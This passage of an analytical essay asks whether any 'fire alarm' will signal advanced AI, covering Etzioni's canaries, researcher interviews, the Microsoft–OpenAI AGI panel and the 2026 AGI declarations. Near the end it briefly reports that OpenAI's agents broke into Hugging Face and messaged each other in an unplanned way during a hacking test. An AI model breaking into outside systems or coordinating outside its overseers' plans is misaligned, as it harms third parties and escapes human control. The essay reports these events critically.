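She also points out that people have acted on many dangers without an alarm. A few biologists became worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their concern spread until scientists held a conference on the risks at Asilomar in California. In 1976 a report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and several countries then banned some uses of them. The report came nine years before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole.

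Grace therefore expects embarrassment to slow people down but not stop them from acting. As evidence builds up, a few people risk looking foolish, and others find it easier to follow. She does not claim that this will happen fast enough for AI. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Beyond fire alarms*, a reader replied that even if alarms are rare, their absence could be very harmful, because people have no other reliable way to learn all at once that it is time to act. That seems fair, and it leaves Grace and Yudkowsky disagreeing mostly about how bad the delay would be.

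Research outside the laboratory gives some support to Grace. *Bystander Effect*, a summary of the research, describes a 2019 study of real public conflicts in three cities, which found that bystanders usually intervened. This is consistent with the smoke experiment, because a victim can be more likely to get help from a crowd even when each person in it is less likely to step in. If a lone passer-by would step in 75% of the time, but each member of a crowd of ten would do so only 30% of the time, the chance that somebody in the crowd steps in is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

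People have been warning about advanced AI for decades, but a single warning cannot make a government or an industry change course. Many people have to accept it at about the same time, whereas one person may be enough to stop a fight or report a fire.

### Warning signs chosen in advance

People might find it harder to explain a sign away if they had agreed on it beforehand. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI and was sceptical of warnings about AI risk, proposed several such signs in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four. The table compares them with the situation in late 2026.

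| Proposed sign | What has happened | Why people can still dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited versions of the Turing test | Models do very well on them | The tests turned out to be easier than they looked |
| Fully self-driving cars | Taxis without drivers carry passengers in several cities | They do not drive everywhere |
| AI doctors | AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosing many written cases | Human doctors still examine and treat patients |
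| AI that formulates its own learning problems | Agents can plan and run experiments | They still do poorly on some open-ended research |

One limited version of the Turing test uses *Winograd schemas*, which ask what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", does "it" refer to the trophy or the suitcase? A machine was supposed to need common sense to answer.

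At a conference a few years earlier, Yudkowsky had asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. The forecast seems to have held, but only just, since a model had scored 90% on the best-known set by the end of 2019.

The researchers who reported that score worked at Etzioni's own institute, and they warned that such tests probably overstated machines' common sense. This warning sign had arguably appeared before Etzioni's article was published, and experts quickly found a respectable reason to ignore it. They may well have been right, since the model could do little else.

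Whether a sign has appeared also depends on how it is worded. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) describes the same article as proposing conversation systems that can answer complex queries. ChatGPT and its successors clearly meet that description. Nobody in a position to slow AI development seems to have treated this, or any of the other signs, as decisive.

Etzioni also expected that, once a canary had collapsed, there would be ample time to design reliable off-switches and decide what AI should not be allowed to do. His proposal depended on having that time, which might not be available if progress is fast or if people spend years arguing about whether the canary has really collapsed.

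*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) suggests a more systematic way to choose the signs. Experts list milestones on the way to some important event, such as the arrival of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and draw a diagram showing which milestones would help bring about others. The canaries are the milestones that many others depend on. If experts thought that better memory would help with four other abilities and better robotic hands with only one, memory would be the better canary.

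Cremer and Whittlestone point out that a diagram would make some of the disagreements between experts visible, whereas surveys that ask when advanced AI will arrive do not explain why experts disagree or what would change their minds. They also want the public to help decide what to do when a sign appears, while there is still time to influence the technology.

But choosing the right milestone does not settle whether anyone has reached it. One of their possible indicators is a new method that supports natural language understanding. Some people would say language models have understood language for years, and others would say they never have. A useful indicator would need a test, and the test would be open to the same objection as Winograd schemas.

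### What would change researchers' minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 AI researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

The interviewers asked about AI that could automate AI research, a narrower subject than AGI. They asked which milestones might indicate a rapid acceleration and what evidence would change the researchers' minds. Twenty-two of the interviews covered this.

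| Milestone | Times named | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | 8 | AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct |
| A demonstration of research ability | 5 | AI trains a small language model with very little help |
| Growth in productivity | 3 | Companies no longer need researchers |
| Help for human researchers | 3 | AI makes researchers ten times as productive |
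| Secrecy | 2 | Companies keep their most advanced systems for internal use |

Two of the 22 researchers picked at random would have named the same one of these milestones at most about 20% of the time, even if each mention came from a different person. A development that convinced one of them might therefore not convince another.

Some of the milestones have since been reached, at least in part. AI writes most of Anthropic's code and has proved famous conjectures, in one case with models that the public could not use. A tenfold increase in researchers' productivity is much harder to reach. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, which does not suggest that anyone has achieved a tenfold increase.

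One company researcher preferred to track the length of the tasks that AI could complete, because the trend could be used to predict dates. The researcher assumed that this length doubled every four months and that tasks taking a person 40 hours were about five doublings away, so AI would reach them in spring 2027. A forecast like this is easier to check than most, but people could still disagree about what followed from it.

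The interviews also give some evidence that embarrassment matters. One doctoral student said an academic who talked about an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. Researchers at the leading companies, by contrast, said their managers encouraged them to discuss such scenarios.

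The academics may still have been right. AI has a long history of broken promises, AI companies want to impress investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. But both groups were under some pressure to reach the conclusion their colleagues preferred, so more evidence might not have led them to agree quickly.

The researchers were also divided over *red lines*, which are limits that should trigger a strong response if crossed. A forecaster explained that an abstract limit, such as "no autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure, while a precise one, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger. Another researcher worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. Five of the 25 clearly preferred to require more openness from companies, so that governments could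 decide what to do as events unfolded. That avoids choosing the wrong limit now, but leaves people to argue later about what the information means.

### A panel to declare AGI

The expert panel in Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement of October 2025 was a formal procedure for deciding whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI could declare that it had built AGI, but the panel would have to confirm this. A commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu (2026) explains what depended on the verdict:

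- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided, including models built after AGI.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain if the panel said yes, and Microsoft if it said no. In principle, this was a good reason to ask somebody independent. But the panel would still have needed to turn OpenAI's loose definition into something it could check. Whichever company lost would have had a strong incentive to dispute the method.

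In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the procedure had not changed. On 27 April they revised the agreement. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products until 2032, but other companies could now be granted one too. OpenAI's payments now had a fixed end date, so a verdict from the panel would no longer stop them.

The panel could have worked somewhat like a fire alarm. It would have given named experts the job of answering the question, so none of them would have had to volunteer an embarrassing opinion, and governments would have found its verdict hard to ignore. But the companies had designed it to settle a commercial question, and once they had settled that another way, they had little reason to pay for an answer that might alarm the public or start a dispute.

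### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over four months later, on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and, speaking for himself, said "I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". In the same post he mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems and that 400,000 more chips were coming.

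AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both also had commercial reasons for their statements and risked little by being wrong. Under the October agreement, a declaration by OpenAI would have started a formal review with a lot of money at stake, but by September it was only an opinion. The statements were therefore weak evidence that AGI had arrived, although Brockman's had some value because he had seen more of OpenAI's models than the public had.

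The best outside evidence came from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. With OpenAI software that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, it scored about 99% (AGI Society gives 99.9% and Huxiu 98.55%). It also solved 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median person. According to Huxiu, the designers had thought people might stay more efficient than AI for a long time.

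A sceptic who had picked ARC-AGI-3 as an early warning sign of advanced AI would now have to explain why the sign had appeared. ARC Prize nevertheless cautioned that a near-perfect score should not by itself count as proof of AGI. This is reasonable, because the test measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in small games, and an AI might do that well but fail at long projects or physical work. It also means that a high score could not raise the alarm on its own, even though the test was designed by the people best placed to raise it.

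Critics also disagreed about what the higher score measured, although they accepted the scores themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports warnings from independent researchers and benchmark designers that Astra's records depended on heavy prompt optimisation rather than on general intelligence. The Huxiu commentary takes almost the opposite view, arguing that people also rely on notes, calculators and colleagues, so it is sensible to measure the whole system of model, memory and tools.

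Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang with a test he had already proposed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who was more optimistic about AI. The test consisted of ten very different tasks, and an AI that could do at least eight of them would provide strong evidence of general intelligence. This comes close to what Etzioni wanted, since a sceptic and an optimist chose the test before they knew the result. But it bound only the two of them, and Huang had never said he would wait for an AI to pass it.

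The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the approach to AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination is clear from far away, but its boundary becomes vaguer as the driver gets closer. An hour from San Francisco, passengers who set out from Chicago could agree that they had come a long way, but they might still argue about whether they had arrived. A better map would not help, because they would be arguing about what counts as the Bay Area.

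If the comparison is right, AGI may get harder to declare as AI improves, because a distant forecast can treat AGI as a single thing, while an actual system has many strengths and weaknesses. Astra could master a new game in fewer moves than most people, and people could still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

### Acting without agreement

An official does not need to settle that argument before acting. Suppose inspecting a company's internal models would cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the models were dangerous. The inspection is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above 1%, so an official who puts the chance at 5% and another who puts it at 80% should both approve it. If the proposal were instead to prevent the same harm by stopping the company's training for six months, at a cost of $300 million, the chance would have to be above 30%, and the two officials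 would disagree.

People can also agree that AGI exists without agreeing to do anything about it. Huang announced its arrival and the delivery of more chips in the same post. Someone who thinks AGI is safe and useful has no reason to treat its arrival as an emergency.

The response to the year's incidents shows that companies and governments can act while the term "AGI" is in dispute, without first establishing that AGI exists. In June, American officials used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in late September, about two months after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Live Science reported in October that safety concerns had also led OpenAI to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that AI executives had jointly called for a slowdown in AI research.

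Yudkowsky was right that impressive achievements would not produce agreement. In 2017 he imagined a sudden flood of papers in which AI met one deep challenge after another, and predicted that experts would still disagree. Something like that flood arrived in mathematics in 2026, and the disagreement continued. But he also expected people to feel nervous about saying in public that AGI was close. By September 2026 that nervousness had largely disappeared at the leading companies, and some executives had more to gain from saying AGI was close than from keeping quiet.

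His view that people would wait too long is harder to judge. The pause and the joint call suggest that people can respond before a catastrophe. But they were responding to break-ins, which had identifiable victims, rather than to advances in AI's abilities. They might not react the same way to a dangerous system that harmed nobody at first.

The joint call is the closest thing so far to the kind of alarm Grace considered most plausible. She suggested that a famous scientist calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than a new AI achievement would be, because it changed what other people could say without embarrassment. An official can hardly be accused of panic for proposing a slowdown when the heads of AI companies have asked for one.

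Public agreement may still not lead to action. Suppose three companies would each be glad to slow down for six months if the other two did, but would lose customers by slowing down alone. All three could sincerely sign the same statement and still carry on as before, because none trusted the others to slow down. They would need some way to check on each other.

Yudkowsky offered a test for telling honest uncertainty from social discomfort. Someone who thinks the evidence is too uncertain to act on imagines that everyone else shares their estimate and thinks it right to act. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty was not the main thing stopping them.

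An organisation can also make the decision before the pressure begins. Grace points out that fire alarms exist because people built them, and that someone who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency does not look frightened. OpenAI could have required staff to stop any test in which agents communicated in an unplanned way. Under that rule, the staff on call would have stopped the hacking test in June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, without having to judge how serious the agents' messages were. They would also have stopped some harmless tests, and would have had to keep following the rule after the first few false alarms.
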